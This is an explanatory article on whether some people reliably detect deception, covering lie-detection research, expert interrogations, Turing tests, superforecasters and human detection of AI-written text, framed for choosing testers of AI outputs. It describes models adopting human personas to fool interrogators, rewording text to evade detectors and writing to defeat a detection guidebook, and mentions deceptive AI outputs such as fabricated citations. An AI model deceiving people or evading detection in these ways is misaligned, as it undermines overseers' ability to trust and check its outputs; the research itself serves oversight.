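All four numbers are correlations. The 0.21 is the typical correlation between whether someone is lying and whether judges think so. The 0.36 measures how well a statistical formula can predict lying from the cues, averaged over 59 sets of speakers. The 0.63 measures how well a similar formula predicts the judges' verdicts. It would be 1 if the cues determined every verdict in a consistent way. The 0.93 is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and shows that judges mostly give weight to the right cues.

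This contradicts a common explanation of why people are bad at catching liars. In surveys, people usually say that liars avoid eye contact, which is not a valid sign of lying. But their verdicts correlate only weakly with eye contact (−0.15) and much more strongly with how incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49) the speaker seems. People apparently don't know how they reach their judgments, which is another reason to be careful with the wizards' explanations of what they noticed.

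The 0.93 is the least certain of the three. Hartwig and Bond calculated it from the other numbers by assuming that what one formula missed was unrelated to what the other missed. If the two were slightly related, as they tend to be in other lens model research, the match falls to between 0.73 and 0.86, which is still good.

A judge who used the cues with perfect consistency would improve from 0.21 to about 0.33. Learning exactly which cues to trust would add only another 0.03. After that, the judge could improve only by using something the researchers hadn't measured. In other areas where psychologists have used the model, cues predict the truth with an average correlation of 0.80.

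A correlation of 0.36 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.77, so someone who made the best use of the measured cues would be right about 65% of the time. A wizard who scored 80% on such material would have to notice something the researchers had missed. But in the top quarter of the 59 sets, the correlation was 0.65 or more, enough for an accuracy of 80%. A test made from those speakers could reveal differences in skill that a typical test would hide.

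Weak cues limit the best scores, but they don't fully explain why people differ so little. Even if nobody could score above 65%, ability could vary more than Bond and DePaulo estimated. If a tenth of people reached 65% and the rest averaged 53%, the standard deviation of ability would be 3.6 points. If Bond and DePaulo's estimate of 0.8 points is right, such people are much rarer than one in ten. If the true standard deviation is nearer 3 points, they might not be much rarer than that.

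Weak cues also help explain why training has achieved so little. In one experiment that Hartwig and Bond describe, researchers taught some people real signs of lying and others made-up ones, and both groups improved slightly. Hartwig and Bond recommend making the cues stronger, for instance by questioning speakers in ways that make lying harder.

Outside the laboratory, people often uncover lies over days or weeks, using other information. Bond and DePaulo told Science News that researchers should study this kind of detection too. An annotator who can look up a citation or run a model's code has evidence that the judges in these experiments lacked, so the finding that people differ little at reading strangers doesn't imply that they differ little at checking AI outputs.

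### Whether the same people do well twice

*The reliability of lie detection performance* reports further experiments on why students' scores held steady over a week with the videos of children but not with those of adults. The speakers' age didn't explain the difference, and neither did the type of interview or whether the lies arose naturally or at the experimenters' request.

The students found every type of lie difficult, including those on which their scores were highly reliable. Scores can be reliable even when accuracy is low, because some people may consistently do a little better than chance on a set of videos while others consistently misread the same child. An average over 247 samples can easily hide materials on which people differ consistently. Nobody yet knows what those materials have in common, so a developer would have to retest people on its own materials to find out whether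 they differ consistently there.

Law and colleagues suspected that speakers' words might obscure differences in how well people read voices and faces. They asked 126 English-speaking students in Sydney to judge whether 12 people speaking German were lying, and excluded the three students who understood German fluently. The students heard the speakers, saw them, or both. In a second study, 117 native German speakers did a similar task with more speakers. Neither study found meaningful differences in ability.

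One of Bond and DePaulo's tests compares each judge's accuracy on truths with their accuracy on lies. Skilled judges should do well on both, so across people the two scores should rise together. A judge who tends to believe people will do well on truths and badly on lies, which pushes the correlation below zero. The correlation was −0.09, so there was no sign that skill at judging both outweighed people's tendencies to believe or disbelieve.

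However, a test with only twelve speakers is short. If each student judged each speaker once and true ability had a standard deviation of 3 points, the test's reliability would be only 0.04. Even a standard deviation of 10 points would give a reliability of about 0.33. The first study could easily have missed modest differences in ability, so its null result adds less to the meta-analysis than its title suggests.

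Law and colleagues also tested the students' intelligence, hearing, emotion recognition and personality, reasoning that a real ability to detect lies should be related to some of these. Earlier research had found weak or no relationships between lie detection and intelligence or personality. Wright and colleagues (2012) also note that no such measure reliably predicts who will be good at spotting lies. They accept that existing studies show no stable differences between people, but argue that this holds only for the kinds of experiment used so far.

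### Confidence is a poor guide

Self-ratings may not reliably identify good lie detectors. In *Individual differences in self-reported lie detection abilities*, Fernandes, Jonauskaite and colleagues (2023) asked 487 young French speakers, most of them students in Lausanne, whether they could tell when someone was lying. About 82% said yes, but only 55% put their accuracy above 50%. At least a quarter of the participants therefore said they could recognise a liar but rated their accuracy no better than chance.

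Fernandes and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's confidence in their ability to detect lies was unrelated to their performance, though they did not test how well their own participants detected lies. The same problem arises among professionals. *The truth about lies*, a 2010 review of research on high-stakes deception, describes the typical result as "mediocre performance sometimes combined with inflated confidence", and calls this a recipe for disaster in forensic work.

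A judge's confidence may give some information about whether a statement is true, even if it doesn't show how accurate the judge is. A meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, cited by Hartwig and Bond, found that people felt more confident after watching someone tell the truth than after watching someone lie, whichever verdict they gave. In another study, people judging someone close to them reported more suspicion after a lie, even though their explicit verdicts were inaccurate. A developer could therefore learn something by asking judges how sure they are about each item.

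Asking candidates how good they are at catching lies is much less promising. In a second survey of 386 students, Fernandes and colleagues found that students rated their own ability more highly if they trusted strangers and people of other religions or nationalities less, or if they were more inclined to present themselves favourably.

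## Experts who question instead of watching

The 54% average for lie detection comes mostly from judges who could watch, listen or read, but could not ask the speaker anything. Police officers can usually ask questions, and so can people who test AI models. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), experts could ask whatever they liked and were almost never wrong.

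### The cheating game

The experiments used a game that Timothy Levine's laboratory at Michigan State University had developed to produce realistic lies while letting researchers reliably know who was lying. The National Communication Association's *To Catch a Liar* (2009) describes the game. A student arrives for what seems to be a study of teamwork and plays a trivia game for cash with a partner who secretly works for the researchers. The questions are so hard that most teams miss most of them. Partway through, the experimenter takes a phone call and leaves the room, leaving the answers behind in a folder within easy reach. The partner suggests cheating, but backs off if the student doesn't want to. Afterwards, an interviewer questions the student on video.

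The partner can tell the researchers whether anyone cheated. The students decide for themselves whether to cheat and whether to lie about it. Both cheaters and innocent students have good reason to want the interviewer to believe them.

In the first experiment, one expert interviewed 33 students. The expert had qualified in the Reid Technique, an interrogation method, and trained police and military interrogators. *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) reports that the interviews lasted about four minutes. The expert asked students how they had known the answers they got right, how someone might have cheated, and what their partner would say when interviewed next. The expert also threatened an investigation if they had cheated to sabotage the study, but said that cheating for the money wouldn't be so bad.

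In the second experiment, five US federal agents, each using their own style, interviewed 89 students for between three and about 18 minutes. This time either the student or the partner might have cheated. The agents identified the right culprit, or correctly said there was none, in 95.5% of the interviews.

Levine and colleagues then showed tapes of the interviews to other students, 136 in the first experiment and 34 in the second. Jarrett gives the first group's accuracy as 92.7%, but the figure in the paper's abstract is 79.1%.

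| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Expert interviewers | 1 | 5 |
| Interviews | 33 | 89 |
| Interviews where someone had cheated | 4 (12%) | 40 (45%) |
| Cases of cheating that ended in a confession | 4 | 34 |
| False confessions | 0 | 0 |
| Experts' accuracy | 100% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy of students who watched tapes | 79.1% | 93.6% |

Students with no training reached 93.6% accuracy just by watching, so judging the answers can't have been the difficult part. Levine and colleagues conclude that the experts are skilled at prompting answers that reveal the truth, which ordinary people can then interpret. A developer would therefore look for people who are good at questioning, and almost anyone could judge the answers.

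### How much the confessions explain

A 2014 press release on Medical Xpress, *Experts close to perfect in determining truth in interrogations*, puts the odds against the first expert's perfect score at 100 million to one. The odds against getting all 33 judgments right by flipping a coin are about 8.6 billion to one. But only four of the 33 students had cheated, so a judge who called every student honest would have been right 88% of the time, and one who made exceptions only for those who confessed would have been right every time.

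In the second experiment, the same rule gives the right answer in 83 of 89 interviews (93.3%). The students who watched those tapes scored 93.6%, so they may have done little more than notice who confessed. The students in the first experiment were much less accurate than the rule. If their tapes included the confessions, they must have wrongly accused many innocent people.

The federal agents did better than the rule, making only two mistakes. Six cases of cheating produced no confession, so the agents must have caught at least four of them, and they wrongly suspected cheating in at most two of the 49 honest games. Even if they caught only four and wrongly suspected nobody, that would be very hard to do by luck. Someone who randomly picked four of the 55 interviews without a confession would find four cases of cheating about once in 23,000 attempts. The agents could therefore probably tell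 who was lying, but the evidence comes from just six cases of cheating.

It is less clear that this took expertise. Vrij, Meissner and Kassin (2015) criticised the experiments in *Problems in expert deception detection and the risk of false confessions*. Levine and Blair (2018), in *Accurate expert deception detection*, summarise their argument as a claim that the task was so easy that anyone could have done it perfectly. Levine and Blair reject its premises and maintain that accuracy can be high when a skilled interrogator is free to seek honest confessions. The obvious test would be to have untrained people conduct some of the interviews, but both experiments used only experts. The results also don't show that some experts are better than others. Three of the five agents made no mistakes, and the lowest score, 94.7%, would result from one mistake in 19 interviews.

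The risk of false confessions is also hard to judge from so few people. None of the 78 interviews where nobody had cheated produced one, but the true rate could still be nearly 4%. Telling students that cheating for money wouldn't be so bad resembles minimization, a tactic in which an interrogator plays down an offence to make it easier to admit. This might also lead innocent people to confess. Meissner and Kassin had already helped to design an experiment that could measure this effect, described in *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm* (Russano, Meissner and colleagues, 2005). Researchers accuse both guilty and innocent participants of cheating, and compare how often each group confesses under minimization and offers of leniency.

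### Good questions and good questioners

Whether questioning someone makes their lies easier to detect depends on the questions. Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection* describes a "probing effect", in which observers are more likely to believe a person who has been questioned than one who gives the same answer unprompted, but are no more accurate. In earlier work with the cheating game, interviewers first asked whether any cheating had occurred. When they followed up with "Why should I believe you?", observers were right 50% of the time or less, apparently because honest people had trouble answering and looked guilty. When they instead asked what the person's partner was going to say, observers were right 70% of the time. Honest students knew the answer, but cheaters had to guess whether their partner would confess.

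Levine, Blair and Clare (2014), in *Diagnostic Utility*, ran six studies of how questioning affects the detection of deception. In the last, changing the questions raised observers' accuracy from 32% to 73%. Some questions led federal investigators, but not students, to do worse than chance when judging the answers.

This counts against the idea of a gifted interrogator, since anyone can read a good question from a list. Observers of the scripted interviews did not come close to the agents' 97.8%, but they didn't have 34 confessions to help them.

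Question wording doesn't always have such large effects. In another experiment that gave people a chance to cheat for cash, four styles of questioning made little difference to observers' accuracy. Observers were right 72% of the time overall, but 62% after the researchers excluded confessions and adjusted for the share of cheaters. But confronting people with false evidence produced far more confessions than questions that didn't accuse them (80% against 20%).

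Levine's review *Active Deception Detection* distinguishes three things a questioner can do: gather facts to check the story against, prompt revealing answers, and encourage honest admissions. The first may be the most useful when the speaker is a language model. *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (Social Science Space, 2015) describes research in which holding back a piece of evidence to see whether the suspect contradicted it raised accuracy to 85%. A tester could do the same by reading the log of a model's actions and then asking the model what it did.

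Other researchers have repeated the work on questions, though not the expert interviews. Buckley and Fränz (2016), at the US Naval Postgraduate School, showed international military officers tapes from the cheating game with different sets of questions. The officers were more accurate when the questions were about the content and context of what had happened, but those who counted as experts did worse than the rest.

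Any skill learned on the cheating game may also not extend far. In *Producing deception detection expertise* (Blair, Levine and Vasquez, 2015), 19 graduate students judged six sets of videos over eight weeks and were told after each video whether they had been right. Over five sets about cheating on an exam, their accuracy rose from about 69% to about 89%. On the sixth set, which was about a mock robbery, they scored 46%. The students had apparently learned how people talk about cheating on that exam. A developer that trains its testers on one model's fabricated citations should expect a similar drop when they judge another kind of deceptive output.

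### Questioning a machine

The closest parallel with AI is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two witnesses, a person and a machine, and has to decide which is which. The interrogator only has to recognise the machine, while a tester looks for false statements, but the machine's role in the game is to mislead the interrogator.

Cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who worked together at the University of California San Diego, have run several such tests. The first two used a simpler version in which the interrogator talks to one witness, human or machine. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), interrogators took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time. Turing's version should be harder for the machine, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. In *Large language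 models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, first released in 2025), Jones and Bergen gave interrogators a split screen and five minutes to question both witnesses.

UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when a prompt told it to adopt a particular human character. They were right only 27% of the time, much worse than chance. LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same prompt, passed as the human 56% of the time. Without the detailed character, the rates fell to 36% and 38% respectively. Interrogators chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. Models also passed in a separate experiment with 15-minute conversations, so the short time limit doesn't explain the result.

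A score of 27% means interrogators noticed a difference between GPT-4.5 and people but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Bergen attributes the models' success to making mistakes as a human would. Interrogators who expected a machine to be knowledgeable and correct would have picked the wrong witness.

Undergraduates at the university did slightly better than people recruited online, possibly because they could ask about shared experience, such as local campus details. But *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Turing test in Finland that a leading language model passed, found that insider knowledge can mislead. Interrogators who believe that no model could know some piece of Finnish culture will take a correct answer as proof that they are talking to a human. Good questions therefore only help interrogators who have an up-to-date idea of how a machine would answer them.

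People do better when the machines are less carefully disguised. In the group chats studied in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), human judges were right 72.1% of the time about who was a machine. The AI participants wrote messages more than three times as long as people's, which probably gave many of them away. AI judges in the same chats were right 46.9% of the time, mainly because they called too many participants human.

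Asking the questions seems to matter in Turing tests too. In a related experiment, people who only read the transcripts were less accurate than the original interrogators, and did worse than chance overall. Levine and colleagues' observers did far better, presumably because they usually saw the expert obtain a confession. Turing-test transcripts typically contain nothing as decisive.

### Which interrogators do well

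Several of these experiments checked whether an interrogator's background predicted accuracy. The earliest, Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), found that people who said they knew more about language models did better, but later results don't agree. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the three-party conversations to test AI judges, reports that the original three-party study found no consistent relationship between accuracy and any trait it examined.

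| Experiment | Predicted accuracy | Did not predict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* | Knowledge of language models, number of games played | Age, gender, education, chatbot use |
| *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* | Age | The other traits it measured |
| Jones and Bergen, three-party test | Nothing consistently | Age, knowledge of language models, chatbot use |
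| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4's written answers | Nothing | Chatbot use |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5's written answers | Chatbot use, when picking out the machine | Chatbot use, when picking out the human |

When researchers test several traits in several experiments, a few will seem to matter by chance. A different trait stood out each time, which is roughly what chance would produce. None of these traits looks like a good basis for hiring, and confidence is no better a guide. In the 2024 experiment, more confident interrogators were more often right about ELIZA but more often wrong about real people.

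Practice is more promising. In the 2023 experiment, accuracy clearly rose with the number of games a person had played, for both human and machine witnesses. But a single GPT-4 prompt accounted for 854 games, so regular players may have learned to recognise particular characters, much as Blair and colleagues' students learned about one exam. People who were already good at the game may also have played more.

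Some interrogators may still be better than others, despite the lack of a reliable predictor, but the three-party test is too short to show whether they are. Each participant completed eight rounds and so gave at most eight verdicts. Even if interrogators' true accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the reliability of their scores would be only about 0.25.

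## Superforecasters: a case where the best judges stayed good

Most of the lie-detection and Turing-test experiments collected too few judgments from each person to show whether the best judges would stay good. A forecasting tournament for the US intelligence agencies collected far more. It is the best-documented case of researchers picking a small group of top scorers and testing them again on new questions, although forecasting an election is a different task from spotting a lie.

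The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, held the tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for questions such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won by a wide margin. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that thousands of volunteers gave the project over a million forecasts on more than 500 events. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that 83% of the volunteers were men and 57% had postgraduate training, so they were not a cross-section of the public.

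### Scoring a forecast

IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. The score is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave the outcome and the result, which is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't.

Mellers and colleagues use the question of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the presidency of Syria by the end of 2016. Suppose a forecaster gave him a 60% chance of staying and a 40% chance of being ousted. He stayed, so the score is

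(0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32

If he had gone, the score would have been 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. Their chapter prints 0.16 and 0.36, which are half the correct sums. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident forecast of the wrong outcome scores 2, and an even split between two outcomes scores 0.5.

Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Lower scores are better, and someone who correctly believes an event is 70% likely can expect 0.42 by saying so, but 0.60 by claiming to be certain. A judge who only answers "honest" or "deceptive" gives much less information, because a lucky guess counts the same as a well-founded verdict.

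Volunteers could choose which questions to answer, so a raw average score would favour people who chose easy ones. Researchers usually correct for this by comparing each forecaster with others who answered the same questions.

### Who stayed at the top

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes how the project chose its best forecasters. Seasons lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions. At the end of each season, the project ranked everybody by accuracy and named the top 2% "superforecasters". The next year it put them into elite teams, with special forums where they could share information and argue.

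In the tournament's second year, the best superforecaster, Doug Lorch, had a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.53 for random guessing. Over the whole tournament, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

*Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, gives two measures of how well accuracy lasted. Across all forecasters, one year's scores had a correlation of about 0.65 with the next year's, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives both figures as proof that the superforecasters weren't just lucky. They are good evidence of that, since only 2% of a group picked by luck should reach the top 2% again, but the two figures are inconsistent with each other.

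The correlation between scores on similar questions in two different years estimates reliability, so the shrinkage formula applies. If scores follow a normal curve, people in the top 2% average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a reliability of 0.65, they should average about 1.6 standard deviations above it the next year. That would still put a typical superforecaster ahead of about 94% of the volunteers. But the cutoff for the top 2% is 2.05 standard deviations, so most would miss it.

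| Correlation between years | Top 2%'s average score the next year | Share still in the top 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all luck) | 0 | 2% |
| 0.65 | 1.6 standard deviations above the mean | 27% |
| 0.80 | 1.9 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 2.3 | 70% |

For 70% to stay in the top 2%, the correlation would have to be about 0.95.

A looser definition of "status" would explain the difference. With a correlation of 0.65, about 70% of one year's top 2% would finish in the top 12% the following year. But Kokotajlo, who cites the page in the book, takes the 70% figure to mean staying in the top 2%, which is the natural reading.

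The correlation may also understate how reliable the superforecasters' own scores were. It covers all the volunteers, including some who answered few questions and whose scores therefore depended a lot on luck. People at the top tended to be more active, which could account for part of the gap. But even with a correlation of 0.80, only 43% of them would stay in the top 2%.

The elite teams probably account for much of the rest. Superforecasters got new colleagues, a title and a reason to work harder just before their second year of scores. If this raised their accuracy by about 0.9 standard deviations, 70% of them would score above the old cutoff. If the project ranked them on the same list as everybody else, their own improvement would raise the cutoff, and they would need a gain of perhaps 1.2 standard deviations for the same share to pass.

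A boost of 0.9 would also bring their average back to about 2.5, roughly where it was when they qualified. That fits a 2015 article by the project's leaders, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, which describes the superforecasters as defying regression to the mean two years in a row. They may have regressed as usual, with the boost from the elite teams making up for it.

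Is a boost of that size plausible? The project randomly assigned some ordinary volunteers to teams or to a one-hour course in probabilistic reasoning. The course improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%, and teams did 23% better than individuals on average, according to the book. These are large effects, but they don't convert directly into standard deviations. Some superforecasters had presumably already taken the course or worked in teams in the year they qualified, so only part of the treatment was new to them. A cleaner experiment would have left a random half of each year's top 2% to work alone.

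Even without any boost, forecasting skill lasted far better than skill at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo's figures imply a reliability of only about 0.004 for lie detection.

### Discovered or created

The 2015 article gives four explanations for the superforecasters' success: their abilities and thinking styles, skills specific to forecasting, motivation, and the stimulating environment of the elite teams. It concludes that superforecasters were "partly discovered and partly created".

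Superforecasters had to score well before anyone gave them special treatment, which is evidence that their skill was partly discovered rather than created by that treatment. They also seem to have made finer distinctions than other people. Mellers and colleagues report that rounding superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 10% made them significantly less accurate. Rounding would not have reduced accuracy if the difference between a forecast of 58% and one of 62% had been guesswork.

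Superforecasters were bright but not geniuses. They scored higher on tests of intelligence and knowledge than about 80% of the population, while ordinary volunteers scored higher than about 70%, according to passages from the book reproduced in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”*.

Mellers has stressed the other half of the explanation, which is that superforecasters worked together. She told Knowledge at Wharton that after joining elite groups the top 2% interacted more and became more accurate in more ways than the researchers could have imagined. In Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, she calls choosing these people and putting them together "our best, strongest intervention". A later analysis by Satopää, Tetlock and others supports this. According to Entropic Thoughts' summary, *Forecasting Accuracy*, most known ways of improving forecasts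 work by reducing noise, meaning random scatter in people's probabilities. Working in a team reduces noise a lot, and superforecasters show much the same improvements as teams do.

Some claims about what makes a superforecaster have less evidence behind them. Tetlock writes that the strongest predictor is "perpetual beta", a commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself, and that it is about three times as powerful a predictor as intelligence. Kokotajlo looked for the data behind this claim and for a definition of the measure Tetlock used, and found neither. The book's portrait of the typical superforecaster also mixes statistical results with impressions from interviews in a way that makes them hard to distinguish.

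A reputation earned in one tournament also may not carry over to another. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* cites a later contest, CSET Foretell, in which a team that included one of the article's own authors had a relative Brier score four times better than the "top forecaster" team's. This is a single result from an interested party, though one who accepts from experience that superforecasting is real, but it suggests that anyone hiring forecasters should look at recent scores as well as the superforecaster title.

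### Finding good forecasters sooner

Choosing superforecasters as the project did takes most of a year. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that small elite crowds beat ordinary crowds three times their size, but that identifying the elite takes thousands of people and hundreds of questions. Selection is less reliable with fewer questions. Researchers have therefore looked for quicker signs of skill.

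*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) studied 743 of the project's forecasters, who made over 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. The best forecasters were better at inductive reasoning, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. They also spent longer on each question and updated their forecasts more often. Predictions from a statistical model that combined people's traits, training, teams and behaviour had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy. But a developer can't use all of these factors to screen applicants, because how often people update can't be observed until they start work.

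*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) compared how well tests and accuracy on earlier questions predict a forecaster's later accuracy. It used data from two seasons of IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, with unpaid volunteers in 2018 and paid online workers in 2019. Before each season, the forecasters took tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. The study then used their test scores, earlier accuracy or both to predict their accuracy on a final set of questions.

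| What the prediction used | Correlation with later accuracy, 2018 | Correlation with later accuracy, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Past accuracy, simple average | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Past accuracy, adjusted for question difficulty and timing | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Adjusted past accuracy and tests | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Once a good measure of past accuracy was available, the tests added nothing. Suppose a developer keeps the top 2% of candidates. On later questions, those candidates would score on average about half a standard deviation above the mean if the correlation is 0.21, and about 1.3 standard deviations above it if the correlation is 0.55.

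In both seasons, a forecaster's record predicted future accuracy better than the tests did after only 20 questions had resolved. For the 2018 volunteers, the number of forecasts they had made was at first the most useful part of that record, and their accuracy became the better predictor only after more than 40 questions. Someone who keeps revising an answer is probably more engaged, and the developer can see this before knowing whether any of the answers are right. The number of forecasts was less useful among the paid workers, who all had to make at least five per session.

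The ranking was also less stable than in the Good Judgment Project. The correlation between the first and second halves of the season was 0.36 to 0.40 in 2018 and 0.54 to 0.66 in 2019, depending on how the researchers measured accuracy. Test length is probably one reason, since the 2018 volunteers answered about 14 questions each on average and the paid workers answered 55. None of these people moved to an elite team halfway through, as the superforecasters did, so their scores better show how long skill lasts by itself.

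Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, likewise describe past accuracy as the best predictor of future accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, has developed short proficiency tests meant to identify good forecasters without waiting months for events to happen. To replace a track record, such a test would have to do much better than the 0.2 that general reasoning tests achieved.

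Another option is to score people before anyone knows the outcome. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe "intersubjective" measures, which compare a forecaster's answers with the consensus of other forecasters. The average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than most individuals, so people who independently stay close to it tend to be accurate too. These measures could be applied to AI outputs whose ground truth is unknown, but they would give a poor score to an annotator who noticed a deception that everybody else had missed. Atanasov and Himmelstein also describe "contribution scores", which measure how much less accurate the group would be without a particular person. That annotator would score well on these, but only after somebody had established the right answer.

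### Why the ranking held

The tournament was unusually well suited to measuring skill. In the sample of 743, forecasters tried an average of 121 questions over two years and could revise their answers as news came in, while O'Sullivan and Ekman's wizards judged at most 30 people. The questions also had outcomes that anyone could check, such as whether a president left office by a certain date, so very little of the variation in scores came from disagreement about the right answer.

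Forecasters could also gather evidence by reading the news, looking up how often similar events had happened and consulting opinion polls. One superforecaster told Kokotajlo that he spent perhaps fifteen minutes a day making predictions and several hours reading and listening to the news. Differences in this kind of effort can last for years and greatly affect accuracy. More effort could help little in most lie-detection experiments, because the judges couldn't look anything up.

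Forecasters also learned how accurate they had been. Someone who gave 90% to an event that didn't happen got a bad score when the question closed. *Superforecasting* contrasts this with police work, where officers who judge whether suspects are lying become more confident with experience but tend not to become more accurate. An officer who believes a liar may never discover the mistake.

The skill carried over between subjects to some extent. When researchers sorted the project's questions by region, format and length, people who did well on one type tended to do well on the others, and a single underlying factor explained much of the variation. However, Tetlock's earlier research found that experts' accuracy declined towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead, and the tournament questions rarely covered more than a year.

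Atanasov and Himmelstein note that accurate forecasters also tend to excel at other quantitative and logical tasks. No one has tested whether they would be unusually good at catching deceptive AI outputs. The conditions that helped them are easiest to recreate for false statements that someone can later check, such as invented court cases. A tester looking for a model's hidden aims may never find out whether they judged correctly, which would make skilled testers as hard to identify as skilled police officers.

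### Competition from AI

AI systems now rival the best human forecasters. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, an October 2026 report by the news agency AFP.

A separate comparison is better evidence because Metaculus has repeated it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

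These results mean that the superforecasters' skill is now worth less to an employer, but not that it was an illusion or has faded. Replacing the professionals with the best bots would have greatly reduced accuracy in spring 2025 but hardly at all by the summer of 2026, at least on the kinds of question that Metaculus asks.

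## People who can tell AI-written text from human writing

Researchers can check immediately whether someone has correctly told AI-written text from human writing, whereas forecasts can take months to check. Most people score close to chance on this task. But in a 2025 experiment, five freelancers who often used language models in their writing work judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one.

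### Early experiments

Researchers who built text generators first used human readers to measure how good the generators were. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, did poorly. When they felt sure, they answered "human" over 70% of the time, although machines had written half the passages. A second group, whom the researchers called expert raters, judged more than 70% of the longest passages correctly.

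Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether a human or a machine had written each of five short texts. The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was the newer GPT-3. Another 1,170 workers first received one of three short trainings: written advice, three practice texts with explanations, or three pairs of texts to compare. The practice texts helped most, but raised accuracy only to 55%. The untrained workers had mostly looked at spelling, grammar and style, which GPT-3 already handled well. The experiment could not have identified an individual who was good at the task, because nobody judged more than five texts.

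*Real or Fake Text?* (2022), by Liam Dugan and colleagues, used a game in which players read a passage one sentence at a time and tried to identify where it switched from human to machine writing. Players differed widely in skill, and some improved with practice, so some people may be good at the task even though average scores are poor.

### Five freelancers and 300 articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, looked for people with this skill on the freelancing site Upwork. They began with five native English speakers of varied backgrounds, who each labelled 60 articles as human or AI. Four of them did about as well as chance, correctly identifying 57% of the AI articles but mislabelling 52% of the human ones as AI. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, mislabelled two of the 60 articles.

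Russell and colleagues then recruited ten more people who, like the fifth, used language models frequently, had edited their output and had a professional background in writing or editing. They first judged five articles that most of the original group had got wrong. The five who got at least four right judged the rest of the 60, and four of them reached the required 90%. These four and the original top scorer became the five "experts" who judged the remaining 240 articles.

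Half of the 300 articles were short nonfiction pieces from eight American publications, such as *National Geographic* and the *New York Times*. A language model wrote a counterpart to each piece from its title, subtitle and approximate length. The annotators did not see the titles or know that the articles came in pairs. They explained every verdict in a paragraph, and nobody told them which verdicts were wrong.

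The first two rounds used articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the third, GPT-4o reworded its articles sentence by sentence, a common way of evading detectors. The fourth used o1-pro, a new model that none of the experts had encountered. For the fifth, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list the clues they looked for, turned the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool a reader who followed it.

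The table shows how many articles each expert got right, calculated from their hit and false-alarm rates. It also includes the better of two versions of Pangram, a commercial detector.

| Round (60 articles each) | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Majority vote | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (used for screening) | 58 | 59 | 54 | 55 | 58 | 60 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 45 | 60 | 55 | 56 | 60 | 59 |
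| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 60 | 53 | 58 | 57 | 58 | 60 | 60 |
| o1-pro | 57 | 54 | 35 | 60 | 58 | 59 | 60 |
| o1-pro, told to seem human | 50 | 53 | 29 | 60 | 58 | 60 | 56 |
| Accuracy in the last four rounds | 95% | 85% | 76% | 97% | 96% | 99.6% | 98% |

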